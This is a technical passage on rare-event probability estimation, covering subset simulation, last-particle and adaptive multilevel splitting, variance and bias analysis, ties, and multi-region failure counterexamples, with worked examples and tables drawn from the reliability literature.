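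The best step size varies between problems, but the best acceptance rate is fairly stable, so Zuev and colleagues recommend adjusting the step size to accept between 30% and 50% of moves. For a probability of 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 samples per level, the best steps reduced the relative standard deviation to about 80% of its value with steps of 1. Achieving the same reduction with steps of 1 would take about 1.6 times as many samples.

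Papaioannou and colleagues automated the adjustment for the Gaussian-preserving move. Their algorithm runs the chains in batches, in random order, and changes ρ after each batch to bring the acceptance rate closer to 44%. In their tests with 100 or 200 inputs, the algorithm gave a smaller spread than either fixed move, without extra evaluations of the score. In one test, two of the 100 inputs had much more influence than the rest, and giving each input its own step size, based on how widely the seeds varied in that input, helped. All these moves use only the value of the score, so unlike moves guided by the score's gradient, they work when the model is a black box.

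### What correlation costs

The standard variance formula adds one term to the formula for independent samples. If pⱼ is the probability of passing level j, the squared relative standard deviation of its estimate is

δⱼ² = (1 − pⱼ)/(N pⱼ) × (1 + γⱼ).

The first level has γ₁ = 0 because its samples are independent. For later levels, with chains of L = 1/p₀ states,

γⱼ = 2 × [(1 − 1/L) rⱼ(1) + (1 − 2/L) rⱼ(2) + … + (1/L) rⱼ(L − 1)].

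Here rⱼ(k) is the correlation between whether a state is above the next level and whether the state k moves later is above it. N correlated samples give the same precision as N/(1 + γⱼ) independent ones. The squared relative standard deviation of the final estimate is then approximately the sum of the δⱼ².

If the correlation in Zuev's example halves with every move, 1 + γ is 2.6 for chains of ten states, and the relative standard deviation of the estimate rises from 17% to 27%. If the correlation falls by only a tenth with every move, 1 + γ is 7.3 and the relative standard deviation is 44%. If no chain ever moves, all ten states in each chain are identical, so 1 + γ is 10 and the relative standard deviation is 52%.

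The observed value was 74%, well above what the formula gives even for chains that never move. The formula wrongly treats different chains as unrelated and the estimates at different levels as independent. When a chain stays at its seed, several copies of that seed can pass the next level together and become separate seeds there. After a few levels, many of the 300 chains may descend from the same few ancestors. Papaioannou and colleagues warn that adding up the δⱼ² usually underestimates the true spread. Here the variance was about 19 times what independent samples would give, so the 27,300 evaluations gave about as much precision as 1,500 independent ones.

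Correlation between samples adds less error when the event is less rare. For a linear problem with 1,000 inputs, a probability of 10⁻³ and 1,000 samples per level, Zuev and colleagues found a relative standard deviation of 28% over 50 runs. A calculation from a single run that treated its samples as independent gave 16%, so correlation roughly tripled the variance. They also simulated a six-story steel frame in an earthquake, using 1,001 normal random numbers to generate the ground motion. The event was that one floor moved sideways relative to the next by more than 0.5% of the story's height, which had a probability of about 0.009. With 1,000 samples per level, the actual relative standard deviation was 20%, while the single-run calculation gave 13%.

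An error bar from a single run can therefore be much too small, especially for very rare events. An error bar from the spread between several complete, independent runs is more reliable, because that spread includes the effect of correlations between chains and between levels.

### What "high dimension" means here

Subset simulation has a reputation for handling many inputs, and the linear example supports it in a specific sense. Let s be the sum of d inputs divided by √d. Under the Gaussian-preserving move,

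s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) z,

where z is a single standard normal number. The number of inputs has dropped out of the equation. If the threshold for s is fixed, the estimates have exactly the same distribution for two inputs as for a thousand or a million. Zuev also ran a two-input version in which the sum had to exceed 9, with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. It needed nine conditional levels, just like the version with 1,000 inputs.

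The reason is that the score depends on only one direction, the one in which all the inputs increase together, and the other 999 can vary freely. The most probable failing vector has every input equal to 0.2, an ordinary value for any single input. A typical failing vector has a length of about 32.3, compared with 31.6 for an ordinary one, so it lies in nearly the same shell. The particles only have to drift in one direction, and each level selects those that have drifted furthest.

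A problem with many inputs can therefore be easy, and success on this one is little evidence that the method works for scores with a more complicated shape. When failure can occur in several separate regions, for instance, the levels may lead all the particles toward the wrong one. Papaioannou and colleagues tested curved scores and a model of diffusion with 200 inputs, but in each case the score led toward a single connected failure region.

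The example also assumes that the input distribution is known exactly, and the answer is very sensitive to that distribution. If the standard deviation of each input were 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of a sum above 200 would be about 35 times higher. A mean of 0.01 instead of 0 would raise it by a factor of about seven. Dependence between inputs has the largest effect. A correlation of 0.001 between every pair of inputs would double the variance of the sum, because there are nearly half a million pairs, and raise the probability from 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 4 × 10⁻⁶. A simulation that assumed independence would therefore underestimate the probability by a factor of about 30,000, however many samples it used.

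Engineers often have to fit the input distribution to limited data, which many distributions could plausibly have produced. *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (Giovanis and Shields, 2021) runs subset simulation once, keeps the levels fixed, and reweights the samples to estimate the failure probability under each candidate distribution. With small data sets, the estimates often ranged over several orders of magnitude, far more than the 74% spread from the simulation itself.

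## Replacing the worst particle: when adaptive levels are unbiased

Subset simulation usually discards 90% of its samples at every level, while the last-particle algorithm discards one particle at a time. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011) developed the last-particle algorithm in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* with digital watermarks in mind. These hidden signals let a disc player recognize a protected file and refuse to record it, but the player must almost never refuse an unmarked file. In 1997 the group responsible for DVD copy protection asked for at most one such false alarm in 400 hours, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per decision, and manufacturers later claimed a rate of 10⁻¹².

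The algorithm estimates p = P(g(x) > b) as follows:

1. Draw N independent inputs and compute their scores.
2. Find the particle with the lowest score. If that score is above b, stop.
3. Otherwise, make that score the new level, and replace the particle with a copy of one of the other N − 1, chosen at random.
4. Apply T Markov chain moves to the copy, rejecting any move that does not keep its score above the level.
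5. Add one to the number of replacements, M, and return to step 2.

The estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴹ, because each of the M replacements cuts off roughly the lowest 1/N of the remaining distribution and so contributes a factor of 1 − 1/N. This estimate is unbiased under two conditions, even though the levels come entirely from the particles' scores. The score must have a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero, and the moves must be ideal, meaning that each new particle is an independent draw from the original distribution restricted to scores above the level.

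### Why the number of replacements is Poisson

The proof uses the rarity of each score s, defined as t = −log P(g(x) > s). Rarity rises from 0 for the lowest scores to −log p at the threshold b. A random input has a rarity above u exactly when its score is in the top fraction e⁻ᵘ, so P(t > u) = e⁻ᵘ. Rarity therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the score function g.

The lowest of N independent rarities exceeds u only if all of them do, which has probability e⁻ᴺᵘ. The first level is therefore exponential with mean 1/N. After the replacement, all N particles are independent draws from above this level. The exponential distribution has no memory, so each rarity exceeds the level by an amount that is again exponential with mean 1. The next level is therefore higher by another independent exponential amount with mean 1/N.

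Points separated by independent exponential gaps with mean 1/N form a Poisson process with rate N. The number of them before −log p has a Poisson distribution with mean

λ = −N log p.

For a Poisson variable M, the average of aᴹ is e^(λ(a − 1)) for any number a. Setting a = 1 − 1/N gives an average estimate of e^(−λ/N) = p, so the estimate is unbiased. Setting a = (1 − 1/N)² gives an average squared estimate of p^(2 − 1/N), and the relative variance is therefore

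p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ −(log p)/N.

For p = 10⁻⁹ and N = 100, the relative variance is 10^0.09 − 1 = 0.23, so the relative standard deviation is 48%. With N = 1,000, the relative standard deviation falls to 14%, and a run makes about 20,700 replacements. These formulas are exact for any N ≥ 2, and an ideal run never returns zero.

### Skew and confidence intervals

The estimate depends exponentially on M, so its distribution has a long upper tail. With N = 100 and p = 10⁻⁹, M has mean 2,072 and standard deviation 46. The median estimate is about 10% below p, and 59% of runs underestimate p. About 95% of estimates fall between 0.37p and 2.2p. With only 10 particles, the median is about a third of p, and occasional large overestimates raise the average to p. The shape of the distribution depends mainly on −(log p)/N, so an event of probability 10⁻¹⁸ needs only twice as many particles as one of probability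 10⁻⁹ for the same relative spread.

The logarithm is easier to work with. M/N estimates −log p, and its standard deviation is √(−(log p)/N). Guyader and colleagues use this to build a confidence interval from a single run. With more than about 100 particles, an approximate 95% interval runs from the estimate p̂ divided by a factor F to p̂ multiplied by F, where

F = exp(2√(−(log p̂)/N)).

A run with 1,000 particles and 20,723 replacements gives an estimate of 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. F is 1.33, so the interval is 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. With 100 particles and 2,072 replacements, the interval is 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. Both intervals assume ideal moves. Like the single-run error bars of subset simulation, they are too narrow when many particles descend from a few ancestors, and we cannot detect this from M.

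The Poisson law also shows how to combine runs. *Moving Particles* (2014) points out that the total number of replacements in K independent runs, each with N particles, is Poisson with mean −KN log p. This is the distribution for one run with KN particles, so we can estimate p by raising 1 − 1/(KN) to the total number of replacements. For p = 10⁻⁹, a hundred runs with 10 particles each give a relative standard deviation of 14%. Averaging the hundred estimates instead gives 26%, because a few large values dominate the average. However, adding up the replacements requires the Poisson law to hold, while averaging only requires each estimate to be unbiased.

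The algorithm can also estimate the threshold for a given probability. To find the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁹, a manufacturer could run the algorithm with 1,000 particles, stop after 20,713 replacements, and use the last level as the estimate.

### The watermark test

Guyader and colleagues tested the algorithm on a watermark detector with a known false-alarm probability of 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. The input was a vector of 20 independent standard normal numbers, and the score was the absolute value of its correlation with a secret direction. The detector raised a false alarm when the score exceeded 0.95. Each new particle made 20 Gaussian-preserving moves, with ρ about 0.96.

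Over 100 runs at each population size, from 10 to 5,000 particles, the observed spread closely matched the formula for ideal moves. With 5,000 particles, the formula gives a relative standard deviation of 7%. A run of that size makes about 119,000 replacements and evaluates the score 2.4 million times, while direct sampling would need about 4.5 trillion evaluations for the same accuracy.

This is good evidence that 20 moves can be close enough to ideal, but Guyader and colleagues call the example extremely regular. The moves also account for most of the computation, because the number of evaluations is roughly T times the number of replacements. Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* that splitting cannot be applied directly when each evaluation is computationally demanding and the number of evaluations is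 severely limited.

### Replacing many particles at once

Each replacement must wait for the previous one, so the algorithm makes poor use of a computer that can evaluate many inputs in parallel. The natural fix is to discard the k lowest-scoring particles in each round, set the level at the highest discarded score, and multiply the estimate by 1 − k/N. When the next level would reach b, the algorithm stops and multiplies the estimate by the fraction of particles already above b.

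Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved that, with ideal moves and a continuous score, this estimate is also unbiased for every k from 1 to N − 1. The main step is to find the average of 1/S, where S is the true probability of exceeding the first level. The bias depends on this average because the probability still to be estimated after that level is p/S. When the level is the k-th lowest of N independent scores, the average is exactly N/(N − k), and the factor 1 − k/N cancels it.

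The cancellation fails if the level sits anywhere else in the gap between the discarded particles and the survivors. Guyader and colleagues quote a bias of order 1/N for the version that Cérou and co-authors had analyzed, in which a fixed fraction p₀ survives each round. If the algorithm puts the level at the lowest surviving score and redraws the whole population above it, the average of 1/S becomes N/(N − k − 1). Each level then raises the estimate by about 1/(p₀N), relative to p. Putting the level halfway across the gap, as Zuev does, roughly halves this bias. In Zuev's example with 1,000 inputs, 3,000 samples and nine levels, it would be about 1.5%, compared with an observed spread of 74%. The bias is therefore rarely worth correcting in a single run, but averaging thousands of runs would not remove it.

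The choice of k has a modest effect on accuracy. This table compares three choices for p = 10⁻⁹, with ideal moves and the same total number of draws:

| Replaced in each round | Particles | Rounds | Total draws | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 particle | 1,000 | 20,700 | 21,700 | 14.5% |
| 50% | 1,400 | 29 | 21,700 | 14.7% |
| 90% | 2,650 | 8 | 21,700 | 17.6% |

Replacing half the particles is nearly as accurate as replacing one at a time, and it takes 29 rounds instead of 20,700. On parallel hardware, replacing half seems better unless you need the exact Poisson law.

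Central limit theorems support the same conclusion for large populations. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, keep k fixed while N grows. They prove that √N(p̂ − p) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance −p² log p, whatever the value of k. According to Bernard and colleagues, this is the smallest asymptotic variance that splitting can achieve. If a fixed fraction p₀ survives each round instead, the variance is larger. With ideal moves it is approximately

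p² × (1 − p₀)/p₀ × (log p)/(log p₀).

Cérou and Guyader prove a central limit theorem for adaptive splitting in which a fixed fraction of the particles survives each level. The theorem also covers Markov chain moves, so it applies to subset simulation as engineers run it. The asymptotic variance is the same as if the best levels had been fixed before the run. Choosing the levels adaptively therefore adds no error to leading order, although correlation between the particles still does. The theorem assumes the score has a continuous, positive density at every level, so it doesn't cover a level on a plateau where many inputs share the same score.

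### Ties and plateaus

Many natural scores break that assumption. An error count is always a whole number, and a capped score is the same for every input beyond the cap. Poor mixing creates ties even when the score is continuous, because a copy whose T moves are all rejected remains identical to its parent. If no copy ever moves, the population ends up as N copies of the best initial particle, and the level can't rise past that particle's score.

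Zuev's coin example shows how badly ties can bias the estimate. The score is the number of heads before the first tail, and the event is a score of at least 30, which has a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. About half the particles at each level share the lowest possible score. Suppose the algorithm removes them one at a time, multiplying the estimate by 1 − 1/N each time, and draws each replacement from all inputs that score at least as high as the one removed. Half the replacements then have the same lowest score. Clearing one level takes about N replacements on average, which multiplies the estimate by (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 0.37, instead of the true factor of 0.5. After 30 levels the estimate is about 10,000 times too low. The opposite mistake is to replace all the tied particles together but multiply by 1 − 1/N only once. With 1,000 particles, this gives a factor of 0.999 instead of 0.5.

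The simplest correction is to count the tied particles. If K of them share the lowest score, the algorithm removes all K, multiplies the estimate by 1 − K/N, and replaces them with particles that have strictly higher scores. In the coin example, K/N averages exactly one half. If all N particles tie, the factor is 0 and the run returns an estimate of zero, as when a population dies out with fixed levels. Those zeros belong in the average, because rerunning until the result is positive would bias it upward.

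Another approach is to break ties at random. Cérou and Guyader give each particle an independent uniform random number and use it to order particles with equal scores. If this number is part of the input, and each new particle must rank above the old one by score and then by this number, ties have probability zero and the Poisson law holds again for ideal moves. *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (2015) instead derives the distribution of the number of replacements when ties remain. It builds on Simonnet's result that jumps in the score's distribution add a negative binomial part to the usual Poisson count. This distribution can be used to correct the estimate, whether new particles must exceed the old score or may equal it.

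These corrections fix the counting, but they don't make a wide plateau easier to cross. If only one input in a million on a plateau leads to a higher score, the moves can still reach it only by chance.

### An algorithm that stays unbiased with ties

Bréhier and colleagues, in the 2016 paper that also discusses the committor function, prove a more general result for systems that evolve in random steps. Each particle is a whole path, and its score is the highest value it reaches before the simulation stops. Two paths can tie even if the state varies continuously. If a path reaches its maximum at the step where it first passes the current level, a copy of it starts from that point, and the two tie if the copy never goes higher. Repeated copying can spread this maximum to the entire population.

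The algorithm handles this as follows:

1. Set the level Z at the k-th lowest maximum.
2. Remove every path whose maximum is at or below Z. Ties can make their number K larger than k.
3. Multiply the estimate by (N − K)/N.
4. For each removed path, choose a surviving path at random, copy it up to the first moment when it is strictly above Z, and continue it with fresh random numbers.
5. Repeat until Z passes the final level or no path survives, and then multiply by the fraction of current paths that actually reached the event.

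The average is correct because the factor (N − K)/N cancels the effect of copying. When N − K survivors are copied to restore N paths, each has N/(N − K) descendants on average, counting itself. The expected final estimate, given everything the algorithm has used so far, therefore stays the same from one round to the next. This makes it a martingale, and a standard theorem shows that its average also stays the same when the number of rounds is random. The proof requires the strict inequality in step 4 and an algorithm that chooses each level using only the parts of the paths up to that level. The result holds for any number of paths, any k and any choice of score.

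Bréhier and colleagues tested the effect of mishandling ties on a particle that drifts downward while moving randomly. It starts at 1, and the event is that it passes 1.9 before it falls below 0.1. Large time steps made ties common. They averaged six million runs with 100 paths for each entry in this table, at two noise levels:

| Treatment of ties, with k = 1 | True probability 3.60 × 10⁻⁴ | True probability 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
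|---|---|---|
| Remove all tied paths | 3.60 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Remove only one path | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Remove only one path, and allow copies of the paths tied with it | 3.26 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

For the rarer event, removing only one path made the average estimate almost 90 times too low. Bréhier and colleagues attribute the low estimates to extra rounds in which the level doesn't rise but the estimate keeps shrinking. The error disappears as the time step goes to zero, so it could go unnoticed in a test with very small steps.

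They also describe a variant that avoids ties. It copies the parent's path up to the step before the parent passed the level, then redraws the next step until it lands above the level. The new path then has its own crossing point, so ties have probability zero if the steps are continuous. Every round replaces exactly k paths and the population can't die out, but the redrawing may slow the simulation.

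Unbiasedness is useful for checking results, because changing the score, N or k should not change the average estimate over enough runs. However, it doesn't guarantee that a typical estimate is close to p, and with a poor score most estimates can be far too low.

The theorem also requires sampling the continuation of a copied path from exactly the right conditional distribution. Simulating a random process forward does this automatically, and a few static problems have a formula for it. The theorem does not cover the Markov chain moves in subset simulation, which only approximate an independent draw. One way to get an unbiased estimate is to choose the levels in a first run and then estimate p in a second, independent run with those levels fixed. The second estimate is unbiased even if the moves mix poorly, as long as they preserve the conditional distribution above each level, but poor mixing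 still increases its variance.

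## Two routes to failure: when the levels lead to the wrong region

Splitting can also give a badly wrong answer even when every step of the algorithm is correct. If failure can happen in two ways, the early levels may favor particles heading toward the less likely one, and the run may never reach the other.

Suppose a system has two independent standard normal inputs, u₁ and u₂. It fails if u₁ ≥ 5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or if u₂ ≥ 4, which has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The true failure probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from u₂. Let the score be the larger of u₁/5 and a term that is 1 if u₂ ≥ 4 and 0 otherwise, so the system fails when the score is at least 1. The score rises steadily with u₁ but does not change as u₂ approaches 4.

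Suppose we run subset simulation with 1,000 particles, levels that 10% of them pass, and Gaussian-preserving moves with ρ = 0.8. The levels rise along u₁, to 1.28, 2.33 and then 3.09. Since u₂ has no effect on the score below 4, each draw or move has about three chances in 100,000 of landing in the u₂ region. A run makes about 6,400 draws and moves, so roughly 84% of runs never reach that region. Those runs estimate only the probability that u₁ ≥ 5, which gives about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and is 100 times too low.

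A particle that does land in the u₂ region has a score of 1, so it passes every remaining level and its copies multiply. The estimate then depends on when the particle appeared. These are approximate figures:

| First particle in the u₂ region | Share of runs | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| In the initial population | 3% | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| After level 1 | 2% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| After level 2 | 2% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
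| After level 3 | 2% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| After levels 4 to 6 | 6% | below 10⁻⁶ |
| Never | 84% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The average estimate over all runs is still about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% of runs that find the u₂ region before level 2, and their estimates are typically more than ten times too high. Only about one run in fifty gives the right order of magnitude.

### Breitung's counterexamples

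The example is a simplified version of one by the reliability engineer Karl Breitung. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, considers a system that fails if u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4. With a limit state function, failure means a value of zero or less, so the levels come down instead of going up. When the function was the smaller of 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂, subset simulation gave the right answer, about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung then replaced 4 + u₂ with a logistic curve that crosses zero at the same point,

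1/(1 + e^(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 1/2,

and reports that the samples went to u₁ = 5 and the estimate fell to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The formula as printed would not do this. The curve never exceeds 1/2, so it would be the smaller of the two terms near the origin and would lead the samples the right way. Multiplying it by a large constant, such as 100, produces the reported failure in most runs. The general point survives: two functions can define exactly the same failures and give very different estimates.

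Breitung's piecewise linear example has been tested more thoroughly by others. Here the limit state function is the smaller of two parts:

- 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond it
- 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond it

Failure therefore means u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5, and the u₁ region holds 99% of the probability. But the function falls slowly along u₁ at first and steeply near the end, while along u₂ it does the opposite. We can work out what share of an ideal population would be on the u₁ side at each level:

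| Probability of passing the level | Share on the u₁ side |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 50% |
| 10⁻² | 1% |
| 10⁻³ | 7% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 50% |
| Failure (3.2 × 10⁻⁵) | 99% |

The problem arises at the second level, where a run with 500 samples keeps 50 seeds, of which on average only about 0.5 are on the u₁ side. Most runs keep none on that side, and the moves rarely return to it. In a run that does keep one, its descendants make up too large a share of the samples, and the estimate tends to be too high.

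*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) reports 100 runs of this case with 500 samples per level. Of these, 77 missed the main failure region. The estimates averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, reasonably close to the true value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but hardly any individual estimate was close to it.

Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, repeated the test with 10,000 runs at each population size and levels that 20% of samples pass. The typical error below is the root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale, converted to a factor. The last column is the relative standard deviation that direct sampling would have with the same number of evaluations:

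| Samples per level | Average estimate | Typical error | Relative standard deviation | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.46 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 138 | 407% | 362% |
| 500 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 78 | 290% | 263% |
| 1,000 | 3.21 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 36 | 192% | 193% |
| 4,000 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 5 | 92% | 103% |

Measured by relative standard deviation, subset simulation has no real advantage over direct sampling here. Its failures are also more misleading, because with 500 samples per level it usually returns a plausible small number, whereas direct sampling would usually return zero, which looks suspicious.

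### Why early levels can point the wrong way

Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, explains the failures in terms of the most probable point beyond each level, which for standard normal inputs is the one nearest the origin. Subset simulation searches for the next level's samples near the current ones. This works if the most probable point moves gradually as the level changes, but that point can jump to a distant place.

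In the paper's example of this jump, the limit state function is the smaller of 0.6 + 0.025(u₁ − u₂)² − 0.1s and 5 + s, where s = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 is standard normal. Along the line u₁ = u₂, the function falls slowly from 0.6 at the origin to zero at s = 6. In the other direction it rises to 1.0 at s = −4, then drops sharply to zero at s = −5. A particle moving towards the nearer and far more probable failure region therefore scores worse for most of the way. In Breitung's run the samples went towards positive s. The failure region there has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an estimate based on it alone would be nearly 800 times too low.

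In the piecewise linear case, Kanjilal and Bect's averages are close to the true value at every population size from 500 up, so Breitung goes too far in concluding that subset simulation is systematically biased. The problem in this case is the enormous spread between runs, although for someone who can do only one run, the difference between spread and bias matters little in practice. Breitung also concludes that nobody should use the method unless they can verify the geometry of the problem.

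Missing a region also doesn't always make the estimate too low. Breitung tested a problem where the system fails when |u₁u₂| exceeds a threshold, which gives four equally likely failure regions. Only 9 of 50 runs found all four, and Breitung expected this to cause underestimates. Kanjilal and Bect ran a version with a failure probability of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. Over 10,000 runs with 500 samples per level, the average estimate was 1.52 × 10⁻⁶, slightly too high. Because the regions are interchangeable, extra particles in the regions that a run finds make up for those lost from the others. The estimate is reasonable, but an engineer who used the samples to list the ways the system can fail would often miss one.

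### Two channels and apparent bias

The same thing happens in systems that evolve in time. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle on a surface with two deep wells. The particle drifts downhill while random noise pushes it around. It starts near the bottom of the left well, and the rare event is reaching the bottom of the right well before the bottom of the left one. It can cross through an upper channel, which contains a third, shallow well, or through a lower channel without one.

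They used the unbiased form of adaptive splitting with 100 paths per run, and compared several scores. Two of them were the distance from the left well and the horizontal position. At the lowest temperature for which they report results, six million runs with each score gave these figures:

| | Distance from left well | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that returned zero | 38% | 8% |
| Nonzero runs using only the upper channel | 51% | 0.04% |
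| Their average estimate | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Nonzero runs using only the lower channel | 48% | 99% |
| Their average estimate | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average of all runs | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The upper channel contains about three quarters of the probability. With horizontal position as the score, almost every run misses the upper channel and gives an estimate three or four times too low. About one run in 2,700 uses only the upper channel and gives an estimate about 2,000 times too high. The distance score is much better even though it gives an estimate of zero more often, so a low rate of zero estimates is not a reliable sign of a good score.

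The published confidence intervals imply that the estimates have a standard deviation of roughly 35 times the true probability when the score is distance, and 700 times when it is horizontal position. Ideal adaptive splitting with 100 particles would have a standard deviation of about half the true probability.

Bréhier and colleagues call one consequence "apparent bias". Suppose we average a few thousand runs with each score and calculate the usual 95% confidence intervals. If none of the horizontal-position runs uses only the upper channel, their average and observed spread are both too low. Their interval is then too narrow and centred too low, and it does not overlap the interval from the distance score. One method therefore looks biased, although both are unbiased. With enough runs the intervals do overlap, but the number required grows as the event gets rarer. At a still lower temperature,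 six million runs per score were not enough.

A second experiment separates the effect of having two routes from the effect of rarity. Bréhier and colleagues used a different surface, which had either one or two routes between the wells depending on one parameter. With one route, four scores had similar spreads, even for events too rare to check by direct sampling. With two routes and about the same probability, horizontal position had a far larger spread than the other three scores. The two routes were mirror images, but horizontal position differed between matching points on them.

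They conclude that a good score should keep the relative chances of the routes roughly constant from level to level. In the piecewise linear example, the share on the u₁ side instead goes from 50% to 1% and then to 99%. The perfect score, or committor function, is a good candidate for meeting this condition, which is one reason to improve the score between runs.

### Remedies that make the failure rarer

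Using more particles helps in every example here, and the large-sample theorems of Cérou and Guyader guarantee that it eventually works under their conditions, but they don't give the number needed. In the toy example, we need about 100,000 particles to expect three in the u₂ region at the start, and direct sampling could solve the problem with little more effort. Kinnear and DiazDelaO note that when the score is a black box, there is no way to know in advance how many particles or how large a move a problem needs. Larger moves barely help in the toy example, where redrawing u₂ completely at every move would reduce the share of runs that miss the region from 84% to about 82%.

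Another approach, from Kanjilal and Bect, keeps one region from crowding out the others by dividing the input space into sectors around the origin and giving each sector its own levels. In the piecewise linear case with 500 samples per level, a good division reduced the typical error from a factor of 78 to a factor of 3. A division that put the main region in the same sector as half of the smaller one left the error at a factor of 76. The obvious choice, one sector for each combination of signs, needs 2ᵈ sectors for d inputs, which is over a million for 20 inputs.

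Kinnear and DiazDelaO's branching method finds the divisions during the run. It takes pairs of samples and checks whether the midpoint of each pair scores at least as well as the worse of the two. If it does not, the samples may belong to separate regions. The algorithm groups the samples by these tests, trains a classifier to draw boundaries between the groups, and continues separately in each part. With the same number of evaluations, it beat ordinary subset simulation on the piecewise linear problem, and it kept a smaller advantage when 48 irrelevant inputs were added. Both methods protect only promising regions that the samples have already reached. They usually can't help in the toy example, because no sample has reached the u₂ region and the score doesn't guide samples towards it.

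A third option is to change the score. Yang, Cao and colleagues, including Siu-Kui Au, agree in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions* (2017) that the results can depend on how engineers write the function for each component of a system. Rescaling the components to a common size removes the effect of arbitrary units but not the effect of curved functions such as exponentials. They propose a generalized algorithm that is robust to such changes if they preserve the order of each component's values and its failure region. The toy example's yes-or-no term doesn't meet this condition, because it erases the difference between u₂ = 0 and u₂ = 3.9. If u₂ itself is available, using the larger of u₁/5 and u₂/4 as the score solves the problem, but choosing that score requires knowing that u₂ matters.

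### Searching for failures first

Breitung prefers instead to find the most probable failure points with an optimizer, starting from many places, and then estimate the probability near each one. To avoid following a single path outwards, Breitung suggests running a new global search on each of a series of nested spheres around the origin. This can work well with few inputs. In the toy example, 15% of the points on a circle of radius 4.5 are in the u₂ region, so even random search would find it quickly. With 20 inputs, fewer than one point in ten million on a sphere of the same radius would be in that region. A larger sphere would make the region easier to hit, but it would also include failures too improbable to matter.

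Rashki and Faes point out in *No-Free-Lunch theorems for reliability analysis* that such searches are not guaranteed to find the global optimum unless the problem has a suitable shape, such as convexity. With many inputs, the most probable failure point may also be a poor indicator of where most failures are, as in the Gaussian problem with 1,000 inputs.

Their main argument adapts a theorem from optimization. If we restrict the inputs to a large finite set and average over every possible function on it, all search algorithms that never repeat a point perform equally well. An algorithm that is better on some problems must therefore be worse on others. But most of the functions in this average have no pattern, while real scores usually have some structure. The theorem is therefore little help in choosing a method for a particular system.

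A simpler argument seems more useful in practice. Any method evaluates the score at a limited number of inputs. If we change the score only at inputs that a run never visited, the run gives the same estimate, however many failures we have added. Every method must therefore assume something about the inputs it didn't visit. Direct sampling needs the weakest assumption, because its choice of inputs doesn't depend on the score.

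### Checks that can reveal the fault

A batch of direct samples is therefore a useful check when the missing region is not too rare. If the estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ in the toy example were right, we would expect about 0.03 failures in 100,000 direct samples. The true average is 3.2, so there is a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure, which would cast serious doubt on the estimate. If the missing region had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the same check would almost certainly miss it.

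Comparing several scores can work for rarer events. Bréhier and colleagues recommend adding runs until the confidence intervals from different scores overlap. If the estimates still disagree, at least one is unreliable, even when the true value is unknown. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the runs may miss the same region under every score. The comparison is most informative when the scores lead runs along different routes, as distance and horizontal position do.

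Inspecting the output of a single run is less promising. Breitung discusses Au and Wang's suggestion to plot the estimated probability against the threshold and look for sudden bends. This may help when the particles move in the right direction but have trouble crossing a gap. But in the toy example, a run that misses the u₂ region produces the smooth tail of a normal distribution, with no bend. The OpenTURNS software library's documentation, *Subset sampling method*, now warns that such counterexamples exist and advises analysts to use whatever they know about the physical system.

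The most common check is to repeat the run with new random numbers, but this is weak because the repetitions share the same score and tend to make the same mistake. In the toy example, five runs all miss the u₂ region about 42% of the time, and ten runs do so about 17% of the time. When every run misses it, the estimates agree to within a factor of about two, but all are about 100 times too low. About 18 runs are needed for a 95% chance that at least one reaches the region. In the two-channel problem with horizontal position as the score, even 100 runs have only about a 4% chance of including one that uses the upper channel alone. A small spread between runs therefore shows only that the particles behave consistently under one score. The same applies to the small spread that splitting gives on transformer activations.

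When a repeated run finds the missing region, its estimate may be a thousand times higher than the rest. It is better to check whether the failing inputs from that run differ in kind from those from the other runs than to discard the estimate as an error or report the median, since either choice would remove the only evidence of the main failure region. If the inputs do differ, a new score or a separate simulation can target that region.

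## Image classifiers under random perturbation

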